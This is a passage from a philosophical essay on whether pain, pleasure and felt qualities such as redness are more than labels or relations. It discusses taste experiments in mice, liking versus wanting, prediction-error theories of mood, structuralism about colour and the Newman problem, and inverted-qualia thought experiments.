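The team also tested whether the mice could still tell the tastes apart. They had trained some of them to sample a drop from a central spout, then go left if it was sweet and right if it was bitter or plain water. These mice chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, and silencing the amygdala made no difference. Eight other mice had learned to lick after a bitter drop and hold back after a sweet one, the opposite of what they would naturally do. They too performed as well as before with the amygdala silenced,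 although these same mice had lost their usual reactions to the two tastes.

In these mice, recognising a taste and being drawn to it depended on different parts of the brain, which fits the idea that valence is a separate quantity added to a sensation. But the signals for good and bad tastes went to different places, which fits two systems better than one signed scale. Wang and colleagues tested small groups, some of only three or four mice. They measured licking and choosing, so their results don't show whether a mouse with a silenced amygdala still enjoys sugar in some way that it doesn't act on.

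The brain also does not neatly separate identifying a taste from assigning it a value. The title of a study by Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding in gustatory cortex*, refers to a code for palatability within the taste cortex itself. In fruit flies, *From perception to valence* (2025) describes early stages of processing that represent what a taste is, and later stages that assign it a value. The later stages also revise that value according to the fly's hunger and past experience, which would not be possible if sweetness had a fixed value.

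### Liking and wanting

Even the positive half of the scale may combine more than one quantity. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure itself, from "wanting", the motivation to get something. He measures liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips after something sweet and gape after something bitter, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when sugar reaches their mouths, so they seem to like it without wanting it.

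In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge showed that wanting can also change before liking does. Whenever a lever appeared, rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting.

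These results make it hard to read valence directly from behaviour, because approach measures wanting, while reports of pleasure describe something closer to liking. They are less of a problem for a signed scale of liking alone. In 2015, Geoffrey Durso and colleagues found that people who had taken paracetamol rated unpleasant photographs as less unpleasant and pleasant ones as less pleasant. The ratings changed as though the drug had multiplied each one by a number below 1, as we might expect if both ends belong to one scale with a real zero.

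Other evidence suggests that pain isn't simply pleasure with its sign reversed. The skin contains sensors that reliably cause pain when activated, but scientists know of none that reliably cause pleasure. Conversely, researchers have found small "hotspots" in the brain where stimulation increases liking, but the evidence for similar pain centres is weak. Rats with damage to one of these hotspots, in the ventral pallidum, gape at sugar as they normally would at a bitter taste.

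### Mood as the trend of surprises

The results so far concern how the brain represents valence. Eran Eldar, Robb Rutledge, Raymond Dolan and Yael Niv try to explain one form of it in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016). Their theory starts from prediction errors, the differences between what an agent expected and what it got. In reinforcement learning, the error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

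where r is the reward and V is the value the agent gives to its situation. For the agent that receives 3 at every step, the error is 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0, since everything goes as expected. After we subtract 4 from every reward and the agent adjusts, the error is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10, which is also 0. An unexpected bonus of 2 would produce an error of 2 in both cases. The zero of prediction error is therefore not arbitrary in the way that the zero of reward is. It marks the point at which things go exactly as expected.

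Eldar and colleagues propose that mood is a running average of recent prediction errors. A simple version is

new mood = old mood + η(δ − old mood)

where η sets how quickly mood changes. With η at 0.5 and a starting mood of 0, two pleasant surprises of 2 raise the mood to 1 and then to 1.5. If nothing surprising follows, it falls to 0.75 and then to about 0.38. Such an average could be useful. An animal that finds more fruit than it expected on several trees can infer that it is a good season and raise its expectations of all the other trees, without having to visit each one. According to the theory, a good mood does this by making new rewards seem better than they are.

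A 2014 study by Rutledge and colleagues supports part of this account. They repeatedly asked people how happy they were during a gambling game. The answers depended less on people's total winnings than on whether recent results had been better or worse than expected, and the pattern held among more than 18,000 people who played the game on their phones. A stronger test would keep the rewards the same and vary only how surprising they were. If people's moods rose just as much after fully expected pleasures as after surprising ones, that would count against the theory.

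The theory is about mood, and it would be much less plausible as an account of all pain and pleasure. A patient who correctly predicts every twinge of a dental procedure still feels the twinges. Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering also objects to the idea that happiness is just improvement. Someone who stayed in one enjoyable state for a long time would still be happy. Once a monkey has learned that a tone comes before a drink of juice, its dopamine neurons respond to the tone rather than the juice, but we would expect it to enjoy drinking the juice. Tomasik also imagines a mind that someone resets every few seconds, each time with new memories of a worse past. The mind would always have the impression that its condition was improving, although it never changed.

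### Pleasure as symmetry

In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Edward Johnson proposes that valence is identical with a quantity, not merely caused by one or correlated with it. He assumes that every experience has a mathematical object whose features correspond to all the features of the experience. This assumption comes from integrated information theory, which identifies a conscious experience with a structure of causes and effects in the brain. Johnson hypothesizes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience.

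A symmetry is a way of moving something that leaves it looking the same. A square has eight, counting rotations, reflections and leaving it where it is. A rectangle that isn't square has four, and an irregular four-sided shape has only one. The number of symmetries can't be negative, so the theory needs something more to separate pain from the mere absence of pleasure. Johnson's colleague Andrés Gómez-Emilsson later suggested treating brain activity as a mixture of waves. Waves that fit together like the notes of a pleasant chord would contribute to pleasure, waves that clash to pain, and noise to neither.

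Johnson predicts that, among brain states with a similar degree of consciousness, the more pleasant ones will be easier to compress. A computer could describe them with less data because symmetrical patterns repeat themselves. Johnson also predicts that stimulating the brain directly with harmonious patterns will feel much better than stimulating it with similar patterns that clash. Experimenters could test both predictions by asking people to rate how they feel. But compressing a brain scan tests the theory only if the scan preserves the symmetry of the underlying mathematical object, and nobody knows how to calculate that object for a whole human brain.

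In an online exchange with Johnson, one critic questioned whether a precise theory of valence would apply to every physical system. The critic pointed out that the molecules in an ice crystal all line up in definite directions, but those directions no longer exist once the ice melts. Similarly, valence might be well defined in human brains and meaningless elsewhere. Johnson replied that he suspects every conscious experience has a valence, just as every particle has a charge. He thinks the alternative is incoherent and that his hypothesis leads to new predictions.

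The theory also faces a problem similar to the one that Newman raised for Russell. The same brain has different symmetries depending on which relations we include in the description. If we describe only which neurons connect to which, we might find many symmetries that disappear once we add the strengths of the connections. Unless the theory specifies in advance which relations count, its supporters could adjust the description until the symmetry matched what people reported.

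### What a perfect valence meter would show

Suppose one of these projects succeeded completely, and a scanner showed 3 whenever someone felt a pleasure of that strength and −6 whenever they had a bad toothache. It would work for strangers, for mixed feelings and for people who had lost the ability to speak. Doctors would find it very useful, but it might still track the contrast between pain and pleasure without explaining it.

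At ordinary pressure, pure water is normally solid at −5 °C and liquid at 5 °C, so we can predict from the sign of a Celsius reading whether it will be ice or liquid. Ice is hard because at low temperatures water molecules lock into a rigid lattice, and anyone who understands the lattice can see why ice keeps its shape and liquid water doesn't. The sign doesn't explain the hardness, since both temperatures are positive on the Kelvin scale, at about 268 and 278, and ice is just as hard.

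The example helps the label theorist, because a steady change in one quantity produces what looks like a difference in kind. But a bare signed scale includes nothing that does what the lattice does. Something in the brain would have to do that, and the difference between hurting and enjoying would have to follow from it. The separate pathways that Wang and colleagues found in mice partly do this, since they help to explain why one taste makes an animal drink and another makes it stop. A quality realist will say that they explain the drinking and the stopping, but not the enjoyment and the disgust.

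Nothing about symmetry suggests that more of it should feel good rather than bad, so Johnson has to use people's reports of their experiences to determine the direction of the scale in his symmetry theory. The prediction-error theory can at least explain the direction of its scale, because a positive error makes an agent more likely to repeat what it has just done. But the program that learns to leave a maze can compute the same errors, and hardly anyone thinks it feels pleasure when it gets out.

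## Can relations of difference alone fix what a feeling is like?

A toothache and a burned finger might both have a valence of −6, but they feel different. A subtler theory replaces the single scale with the differences between feelings. It holds that a toothache is whatever differs from a burn in one way, from an itch in another and from the taste of a peach in a third, and that a list of all such differences would fully describe what a toothache feels like.

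This is a version of the intermediate view, which holds that felt qualities exist but consist of relations. Its supporters can draw on more than a century of attempts to map the differences between experiences.

### How to map experiences

To map colours, a researcher might show people a blue patch and ask whether purple or orange looks more like it. Most people choose purple. A computer program then uses the answers to many such questions to place each colour in a quality space, where colours that people judge more alike lie closer together.

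The judgements determine the shape of the map as well as the positions on it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people judge red to be 1 unit from yellow, yellow 1 from green, green 1 from blue and blue 1 from red, while red and green are about 1.4 apart, and so are yellow and blue. These distances fit the corners of a square, and no four points on a line could have them. With more colours, the square becomes a ring. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, point out that wavelengths of light run along a line, so the map doesn't simply copy the physics. The map is also lopsided, because blues can look darker than yellows.

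Psychologists have drawn pitch as a helix, with notes an octave apart one above the other, and taste as a tetrahedron. Smell has been harder to map. In 1916 Hans Henning drew it as a prism with six primary odours at the corners, which he and two collaborators had chosen during a walk through a botanical garden. Critics replied that starting with six primaries makes a six-cornered shape a likely result. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions the map needs.

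Most of these maps, including the philosopher Austen Clark's, depend on people's judgements about how similar their experiences are. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, thinks such judgements are too unreliable, because nobody can check independently which quality a person has. He prefers to start from what people can tell apart. An experimenter changes a colour sample until a person can only just tell it from the original, then repeats the process from the new sample. This continues in every direction until the person can't perceive the result at all. Fechner had to assume that all just noticeable steps are equally large. Rosenthal says he needs no assumption about the size of the physical differences, only evidence that the person can tell the two samples apart.

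In Rosenthal's view, each quality is identified by its location in such a space. He sees no need to describe each quality by itself, since we understand many other things best through their relations. His method requires stimuli that an experimenter can vary in small steps, so it suits colours and tones better than grief. It also works for unconscious perception, since people can sometimes respond differently to two samples without being aware of either. An unconscious state can therefore have a location in Rosenthal's space, so location alone can't make a state feel like something. He accepts that he needs a further step to explain how the qualities appear to us.

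Holger Lyre and others extend the idea to the brain. They hold that the brain states for blue resemble those for purple more than those for orange, just as the experiences do, and that scientists can find the brain states behind our experiences by looking for this match.

### Having a structure and being nothing more

Everyone in this debate can agree that colours have a structure. For example, orange looks more like red than blue does. A quality realist can explain such similarities as following from how each colour looks, just as differences in height between people follow from how tall each person is.

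Structuralists about experience make the stronger claim that a color's place in the structure of differences is all there is to how it looks. For them, red is like a bishop in chess. A player who has lost a bishop can use a bottle top instead, because all that matters about a bishop in the game is how it moves and what it can capture.

Quality realists also expect feelings to have a structure, so evidence of that structure does not by itself support the stronger claim that structure alone fixes what a feeling is like. Some structuralists claim only that structure is all we can *know* about experience. That would leave room for real qualities that nobody knows about, which seems odd in the case of the look of red. Chalmers (2012) remarks in a later note to *Phenomenal Structuralism* that felt redness seems to be something we can know and think about, unlike the hidden nature of mass or charge.

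### Villarreal's theory of pure difference

Villarreal (2025), in *Materialist Semiotics and the Nature of Qualia*, defends an especially pure form of the stronger claim. He starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that a word gets its meaning from its contrasts with other words. French "mouton" covers both the animal and the meat, while English "sheep" covers only the animal because English also has "mutton". Villarreal thinks experiences work the same way, so the redness of a rose comes from how it differs from green, black, blue and everything else a person can experience.

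Villarreal's main argument uses an example from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A woman wants to send her husband in prison a message in code, using how hot, sweet or milky his coffee is. If the warden decides all three, she cannot vary the coffee and no message gets through. Similarly, Villarreal argues, a mind could not call up the redness of a rose in particular unless that experience differed from its other experiences.

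The example supports the claim that a mind needs differences to pick out an experience, but not that differences are enough, because the warden's coffee still has a temperature and a taste even though it can no longer carry a message.

Villarreal thinks a machine can have qualia too. A perceptron is a simple artificial neural network that multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers and sorts them into classes. He calls it "the qualia machine par excellence", and concludes that phones and bacteria also have qualia. He answers the objection that connections between inputs are too abstract to be redness by saying that redness is those connections when they are tied to visual input. This makes the theory more believable, but it no longer relies only on differences between experiences, because a link to the eyes is a causal relation.

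In the comments, one reader reported that when they attend to a single shade of red or the smell of instant coffee, they notice no differences from other experiences, and that the smell doesn't seem to depend on what they compare it with. Villarreal answered that the differences operate unconsciously, and that whenever he examines an experience he finds only more differences. The reader replied that their own introspection gave the opposite result.

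Another critic agreed that difference is necessary to fix what a feeling is like, but denied that it is sufficient. If red is only what differs from blue and green, and blue is only what differs from red and green, then each is an unspecified thing that differs from two other unspecified things, "so they are all the same". The critic thought the theory did even worse with feelings that seem good or bad, and asked whether pain really has no character except being different from pleasure.

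Villarreal replied that pain differs from every other experience, not only from pleasure, and that "Difference doesn't all mean the same difference". He compared the differences to the weights in a neural network, which can take many values and form complicated patterns. He suggested that pain has its own pattern because it causes changes within many of the senses at once, and described it as an "undesired" way of perceiving. If pain is partly defined by what someone desires, then the web of relations has to include desires as well as similarities, and Villarreal needs an account of desire that doesn't rely on how desiring feels.

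### Three points and six swaps

We can test the critic's objection with simple geometry. A structure-preserving swap exchanges states without changing any relation among them. If such a swap exists, we can't use the structure to tell which of the exchanged states is which. Mathematicians also count leaving every state in place as a structure-preserving swap.

If three states, A, B and C, are each 1 unit from the other two, we can arrange them in six ways, including the original, and every distance will still be 1. Nothing in this structure distinguishes A from B or C, so the critic is right about states that are merely different from one another.

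Now suppose that A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 4 apart. If A and B trade places, the state in A's old position is 3 from C instead of 4. Every other exchange also changes at least one distance, so only leaving everything in place preserves the structure. Each state now has a description that fits no other:

- A is 2 from one state and 4 from the other.
- B is 2 from one state and 3 from the other.
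- C is 3 from one state and 4 from the other.

Villarreal is therefore right that a web of unequal differences can distinguish its members.

The same thing can happen on a scale of pleasantness. Five feelings at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 allow a mirror swap, in which each unpleasant feeling trades places with the equally strong pleasant one. All the distances stay the same, so we can't tell from them which half of the scale is unpleasant. If we move the lowest feeling to −3, the mirror swap fails because there is no feeling at 3. We can now tell the two ends apart, because the lowest feeling is 2 units from its nearest neighbour and the highest is 1 unit from its own.

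A description that fits only one state may still leave out how that state feels. If three villages are 2, 3 and 4 km apart, a walker who knows only the distances can work out which village is which, but not whether any of them has a church. The same pattern of distances could also hold among three smells or three musical notes. Likewise, someone could know that the feeling at −3 is the one with the distant neighbour without knowing that it hurts.

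Structuralists can reply that this comparison assumes what it should prove, because villages have features besides their distances and feelings may not. They can also say that three distances are too few to fix what a feeling is like. Red stands in relations to thousands of other colours, to sounds and to warmth, and perhaps no smell could stand in all the corresponding relations.

Some structuralists appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that, by this lemma, an object's relations to all the other objects in its category characterise it completely, "up to isomorphism". That qualification means the lemma treats isomorphic objects as interchangeable, since they are alike in every way that the category's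 maps capture. The lemma therefore can't show that two experiences with all the same relations feel the same, so structuralists have to argue for that separately.

### Newman's problem

Newman objected to Russell that any collection with enough members has whatever structure we like. His objection also applies to structuralists about experience, however rich a structure they propose.

Suppose we want an itch, the smell of coffee and the sound of a bell to form a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4. We can assign the distance 2 to the itch and the coffee, 3 to the coffee and the bell, and 4 to the itch and the bell. In mathematics a relation is just a list like this, so a relation with the required structure exists among the three experiences, as it would among any three things. If "experience has this structure" means just that some such relation exists, we learn from it only how many experiences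 there are.

In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that Newman's problem threatens theories of consciousness as well as philosophical structuralism. Researchers studying people can avoid the problem by explaining that the relation they mean is how similar two colours look. They can't explain this to a bat, or ask the bat which relation it feels, so a theory meant to cover bats can specify only the bare structure. Other philosophers have taken Newman's problem to show that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities, because something has to give the structure its content.

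Kleiner thinks a better definition is enough. Two shades of red can look similar, and that similarity is part of the experience. Kleiner proposes that a mathematical relation belongs to the structure of experience only if some felt relation stays when it stays and disappears when it disappears. For example, two notes an octave apart may sound matched. They still do if a pianist moves both up by the same interval, but if she moves only one, both the octave and the matching sound disappear. Numbers we invented for an itch, a smell and a bell would fail this test, because no felt relation comes and goes with the relations between the numbers.

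Kleiner acknowledges a limit to the test. The test identifies a structure by the changes that preserve it, and the only change that preserves a very uneven structure is leaving everything in place. The test therefore can't distinguish a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4 from one with sides 5, 6 and 7. Kleiner also proves that, under the proposed definition, no felt relation could correspond to a relation that rules out every swap by itself. So the unevenness that answers Villarreal's critic is a problem for this test. One possible solution is to treat "2 apart", "3 apart" and "4 apart" as three separate relations. Each survives one swap, because A and B, for example, can trade places and still be 2 apart. The three relations together rule out every swap, but Kleiner says this is not a problem as long as none of them does so by itself.

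Made-up relations are a problem for brain research too, because a brain has so many parts that some pattern in it will match almost anything. Paßler and Doerig cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail has no connection to Churchill, and changing it would not affect him. They therefore count a pattern of brain activity as a candidate only if later stages of processing use it and it shapes what people report.

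Neither solution supports the view that feelings are nothing but relations. Paßler and Doerig explain which brain patterns matter for people's reports of their experiences. Kleiner defends claims about the structure of experience by requiring that both its members and the relations between them be felt. A quality realist can accept this requirement and count looking similar as another quality.

### Is one person's red another person's red?

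If two people's colour experiences form the same map, that is at least some evidence that tomatoes look the same to both. Earlier researchers usually compared such maps by assuming that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to another's. To test that assumption, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compared the maps without colour names or any other labels (*Is my "red" your "red"?*, 2025).

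Researchers showed people online pairs of colours from a set of 93 and asked how different the colours looked. There were 426 participants with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly with difficulty telling red from green. The set makes 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no one judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time to make each map.

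A computer then tried to match two maps using only the distances within each. Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j on one map and D′(k, l) the distance between colours k and l on the other. The method looks for a table Γ, in which Γ(i, k) is how strongly colour i corresponds to colour k, that makes

Σ Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l) [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]²

as small as possible. The sum covers every choice of two colours from each map. If we match two copies of the triangle with sides 2, 3 and 4 correctly, all the differences in the brackets are zero. If we match A with B and B with A, we compare a 3 with a 4 and a 4 with a 3, so the total is greater than zero. With two equal-sided triangles, all six ways of matching give zero, and the computer could only guess. The method can therefore succeed only if the map of colours is lopsided enough.

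After each match, the team put the colour labels back and checked the result. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison:

| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
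| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An ordinary comparison would suggest higher figures than those in the third row. In the example Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the distances on the two maps had a fairly high correlation of 0.66. But reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one, which probably caused the matching to fail.

Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that young children and adults judged the similarity of colours in largely the same way, although children's use of colour names changes greatly as they grow up. This makes it less likely that such judgements reflect what people know about colour words rather than how colours look.

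These results count against one kind of hidden difference between people. Suppose that everybody has the same stock of colour feelings, and that how similar two colours seem depends on the feelings themselves. If tomatoes gave some people the feeling that others get from grass, the two groups' maps would not match when red was lined up with red and green with green, because swapping red and green changes a lopsided map. But the team pooled people's answers, so a few unusual individuals could go unnoticed. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person to compare individuals.

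Someone could also have entirely different feelings with the same distances between them, and no judgement of similarity would reveal it. Kawakita and colleagues accept this, and treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes a similar objection to press coverage that treated the study as strong evidence that people share the same experiences of colour.

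Both cite large language models as a warning. Some of these models, which learn mainly from text, can rate the similarity of colours so much like people with typical vision that the label-free method can match their maps to human ones. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* reports that the map of colour-blind participants matched the typical human map for only 7.53 per cent of colours. If matching structure were enough for matching experience, such a model's experience of colour would be closer to a typical person's than a colour-blind person's is. Few people would accept this, though Villarreal might, since he thinks phones have qualia.

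### "All quality is structure"

Integrated information theory is a different kind of structuralism. Its supporters claim that "all quality is structure", meaning the structure inside a single experience rather than its relations to other experiences. Hendren and colleagues think redness differs from other qualities because it is already something specific, whereas on Villarreal's theory those differences make redness what it is.

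*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) uses the experience of reading the sentence "All quality is structure" as an example. The reader sees words side by side on a page, takes them in one after another, recognises marks as letters and sees black against white. The theory tries to break each of these aspects into parts and relations, as a chemist breaks a compound into atoms and bonds.

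Grasso and colleagues begin their account of space with spots, their term for regions of the visual field of any size. The region that the word "structure" occupies contains smaller regions and lies within larger ones. It also overlaps some of its neighbours, and together with each of them it makes up a bigger region. They argue that it would feel like a point if it had no smaller regions inside it, and like the whole visual field if it had no larger ones around it. They look for the same pattern of relations among causes and effects in the brain. They propose that a grid of connected cells, like the one in the early visual cortex, has this pattern, because each group of cells has its causes and its effects among the same cells.

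Time has a similar pattern of longer and shorter moments, but it also has a direction. The word a person has just read seems to slip into the past. Grasso and colleagues link this to grids whose connections run one way, with causes towards one end and effects towards the other.

If the feeling of space depends on the connections in a grid, as this account claims, then damage to part of the visual cortex should leave a gap in what someone sees and also warp the space around the gap by drawing the surrounding regions together. Researchers are now testing this prediction.

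The account is most convincing for space, where people can notice some of the parts and relations. Redness is much harder because, as Grasso and colleagues admit, nobody can find parts in it by introspection. They say the same of the painfulness of a prick. They conjecture that such qualities correspond to structures produced by small groups of tightly connected cells, but they don't yet know what those structures are. They describe a bee sting as a compound of a burning quality, a location, a duration, an unpleasant valence and an urge to withdraw. So far they have worked out accounts of only the location and the duration, but a quality realist would be most interested in the burning and the unpleasantness.

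Kleiner uses integrated information theory as a prime example of Newman's problem, because its calculations produce a mathematical structure without specifying which felt relations the structure describes. Hendren and colleagues reply that each quale has its own internal structure, which explains the similarities between qualia. This helps in one respect, because the theory's relations are causes and effects in a physical system rather than arbitrary lists. But we still need to know which feeling each structure corresponds to. People can compare the structure for space with what they notice in their own experience, but they can't do this for redness or pain, so the theory has no comparable way to connect those feelings with their structures.

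### What a complete map would leave out

Chalmers considers how a structuralist might describe a whole visual experience in numbers. Two numbers give a position in the visual field, and three more give the colour there: how red or green it is, how blue or yellow, and how bright. The experience is then a function that assigns three numbers to every position. He asks how the structuralist should describe the numbers themselves.

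Suppose we describe an experience with a function whose values are sets of three numbers. If we specify that one number measures felt redness, the description seems to capture the experience, but it uses the very quality that structuralists wanted to explain. If we specify only that the numbers concern colour, (1, 0, 1) might be a bright pure red or a bright pure blue, depending on which dimension comes first. And if we specify only that the numbers are dimensions of some experience, the same function might describe sounds spread out in space.

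A structuralist can add further relations to tell red from blue, and the lopsided maps that Kawakita and colleagues found suggest that such relations exist. Chalmers thinks these relations would still not be enough, because Mary, in her black-and-white room, could learn every distance on the map and still not know what it is like to see a rose. He concludes that structuralism about experience is false.

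This argument depends on the same judgement about Mary that other physicalists dispute. Chalmers suggests that a consistent structuralist should deny that a complete description of the structure leaves out any truth about how roses look. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried in 1928 to describe experience entirely through relations of similarity, would probably have called the supposed extra truth meaningless. That position is coherent, but besides a good map of colours, it requires an explanation of why Mary would seem to learn something. A structuralist could say, as Lewis did, that she gains only new abilities.

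Chalmers still thinks much of the science of consciousness should focus on structure. Mary could understand most of what scientists know about colour experience without leaving her room, and people who study the senses of other animals are in a similar position.

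## Could pain and pleasure be swapped with nothing else changed?

If a library swapped the red and green stickers on its books and changed the key on the wall to match, readers would find every book as easily as before. If feelings are labels like these, swapping them should make just as little difference. A quality realist expects the swap to matter a great deal to the person who has the feelings, even if nobody else could detect it. Someone who identifies a feeling with its place in a structure will say there is nothing to swap, because whatever took pain's place in the structure would be pain.

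### Violets and marigolds

Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one person the idea that a marigold produces in another, and the other way round. Both people would call the violet "blue", and he thought nobody could ever find out. In a stricter version, Chalmers imagines a physically identical twin who has a blue experience where Chalmers has a red one. The twin still calls blood and fire engines "red".

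Chalmers doesn't think such twins exist. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* he defends the principle that any system organised like a conscious being, in fine enough detail, has the same experiences as that being. His argument about the twins requires only that they involve no contradiction. If they involve none, the physical facts do not logically guarantee how red looks.

The usual objection is that human colours are too asymmetrical to be swapped without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. A woman born with blue and yellow swapped, but otherwise like everyone else, would therefore say that the most vivid "blue" things looked lighter than the most vivid "yellow" ones. People can also tell apart more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green.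 If her colours were rotated halfway round the colour circle, several bluish reds would look the same yellowish green to her, and she would confuse things that others can distinguish.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three inversions that avoid the problem with yellow. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all three swaps. But other differences between the colours remain. Dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. C. L. Hardin adds that red seems warm and blue cool, and that this may not be only because people associate them with fire and water.

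Defenders of inversion can use an example other than human colour vision. Sydney Shoemaker suggests a creature that sees only in black, white and grey, with the scale reversed. Ned Block says that any possible creature with a symmetrical colour space would refute the view that feelings are functional states, whether or not human colour space is symmetrical. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every quality space must be asymmetrical.

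The asymmetry of colour is a better objection to Locke than to Chalmers. Chalmers's twin has a brain identical to his, so it would say that vivid yellow is lighter than vivid blue whatever it experienced. Its reports would not reveal any difference between them, but it would often be wrong about how its experiences compare. Anyone who thinks the twin is possible therefore has to explain why our own reports about our experiences are mostly right.

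### Three channels and six arrangements

Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, describes more exactly what an inverted twin could do. Suppose a creature's colour experience has three channels, red, green and blue, which are perfectly symmetrical, unlike ours. Each colour is a triple (r, g, b), so pure red is (1, 0, 0). There are six ways to arrange the channels. One leaves them as they are, three swap a pair, and two rotate all three.

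Let S be the exchange of red and blue:

S(r, g, b) = (b, g, r)

Whenever the original has experience x, the twin has S(x). Now suppose the original performs a mental operation f, such as imagining the scene in grey. The same process takes place in the twin's brain, so afterwards the twin's experience should still be the exchanged version of the original's. This requires

f(S(x)) = S(f(x))

In other words, exchanging the colours and then performing the operation must give the same result as performing the operation and then exchanging the colours. Mathematicians say that f commutes with S. Imagining a scene in grey meets this condition, because grey contains equal amounts of red and blue, so exchanging them leaves it unchanged.

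It might seem that both twins could also imagine turning red into green, green into blue and blue into red. This operation is

T(r, g, b) = (b, r, g)

and it fails the test, as we can see by starting from pure red:

- If we exchange first and then rotate, red becomes blue and then red again.
- If we rotate first and then exchange, red becomes green and stays green.

So the twins can't both perform this rotation on their colour qualities while their brains do the same thing. Suppose someone asks them both to give blood the colour of grass, grass the colour of the sky and the sky the colour of blood. The original turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. To the twin, blood looks blue and the sky looks red, so the twin turns blue into green, green into red and red into blue, which is a rotation in the opposite direction.

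Exchanging red and blue passes the test for this twin because S commutes with itself, but it fails for a twin whose red and green are exchanged. The only fixed rearrangement that passes for all six arrangements is the one that leaves the channels unchanged.

More complicated operations can still pass if they pick out a channel by what it is doing. For example, "exchange the strongest channel with the weakest" works for every twin. A creature can also imagine exchanging the colour of blood with that of the sky by looking at both or remembering them. But it can't pick out red by its quality alone. Even its use of the word "red" has to come from comparisons with things like blood, because its twin uses the word for the same things but experiences a different quality.

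Human colour vision lacks this symmetry, partly because later stages of the visual system combine the cones' signals into contrasts of red with green and blue with yellow. The six arrangements therefore describe a model creature. But if any two physically identical twins have different qualities, nothing that happens in their brains can depend on which quality each has.

### Whether anyone can refer to the twin's quality

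R is the original's quality, and R′ is the twin's. In an online exchange about this mathematics, a critic of inverted qualia and a defender of real qualities disagreed about whether anyone could refer to R.

The critic argued that words usually get their reference from something other people can check. "Metre" could refer to the length of a bar in Paris because people could look at the bar. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, the lakes of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. "Water" refers to a different substance there, and a chemist could discover the difference. No similar check is available for R. The original and the twin both point at stop signs when asked what red is, and neither could obey an instruction to imagine R rather than R′.

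The defender replied that this demands a public test for something people know by having it. "This red" refers to the quality the speaker is directly aware of. A carved bishop and a bottle top can play the same role in a game of chess and still be different objects.

The critic then compared R to the hardware of a simulated universe. The inhabitants could sensibly suppose that the computer stored distances in a particular format, but they wouldn't be directly aware of the format. The defender answered that R is the felt red itself, so it isn't hidden from us as the format is hidden from the inhabitants.

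The critic tested this answer by imagining a world in which light and matter carry three colour properties that the laws of physics treat exactly alike. If two of these properties were swapped throughout a room, including in the body of the person there, the person would notice nothing. If they were swapped only in the body, or only in the rest of the room, the person would notice at once. The critic concluded that experience depends on how the properties inside the body relate to those outside. The defender agreed that nobody would notice the complete swap, but held that it would still change the intrinsic part of the experience.

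The critic's example shows what people would notice, which the defender distinguishes from what they experience. But this distinction weakens the case for qualities, because if red could change halfway through a sentence without the speaker noticing, the speaker's direct awareness of red is much weaker evidence that it exists. The critic allowed that the difference between R and R′ might be meaningful even if nobody could refer to either one separately. The defender became slightly more sympathetic to illusionism.

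### A man who enjoys being stabbed

In *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist*, Goff describes an imaginary friend called Inverted Ian. In Ian's world, pain makes creatures pursue things and pleasure makes them avoid things. Eating hurts him terribly, and the pain makes him take another bite, though he has no further goal. Being stabbed feels wonderful, and the pleasure makes him get away from the knife. He seems normal to everyone else.

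Many people who can imagine swapped colours find the case of Ian absurd, partly because pain seems to call for relief, while the look of a colour doesn't seem to call for any particular response. Blue would mark ripe strawberries as well as red does. Ian also differs from the mice in the taste experiments. Their behaviour changed when researchers stimulated a different taste field, but his stays the same even though his feelings are reversed.

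It is also hard to decide how much of Ian's mind to reverse. If he is frightened and wants the feeling to stop, as someone who has been stabbed normally would, an attitude theorist such as Heathwood would count his "pleasure" as unpleasant. If his wishes are reversed too, he longs for the knife to stay in while he watches his hand push it away and hears himself scream for help. That is easier to imagine, but it sounds like a man trapped in a body that someone else controls.

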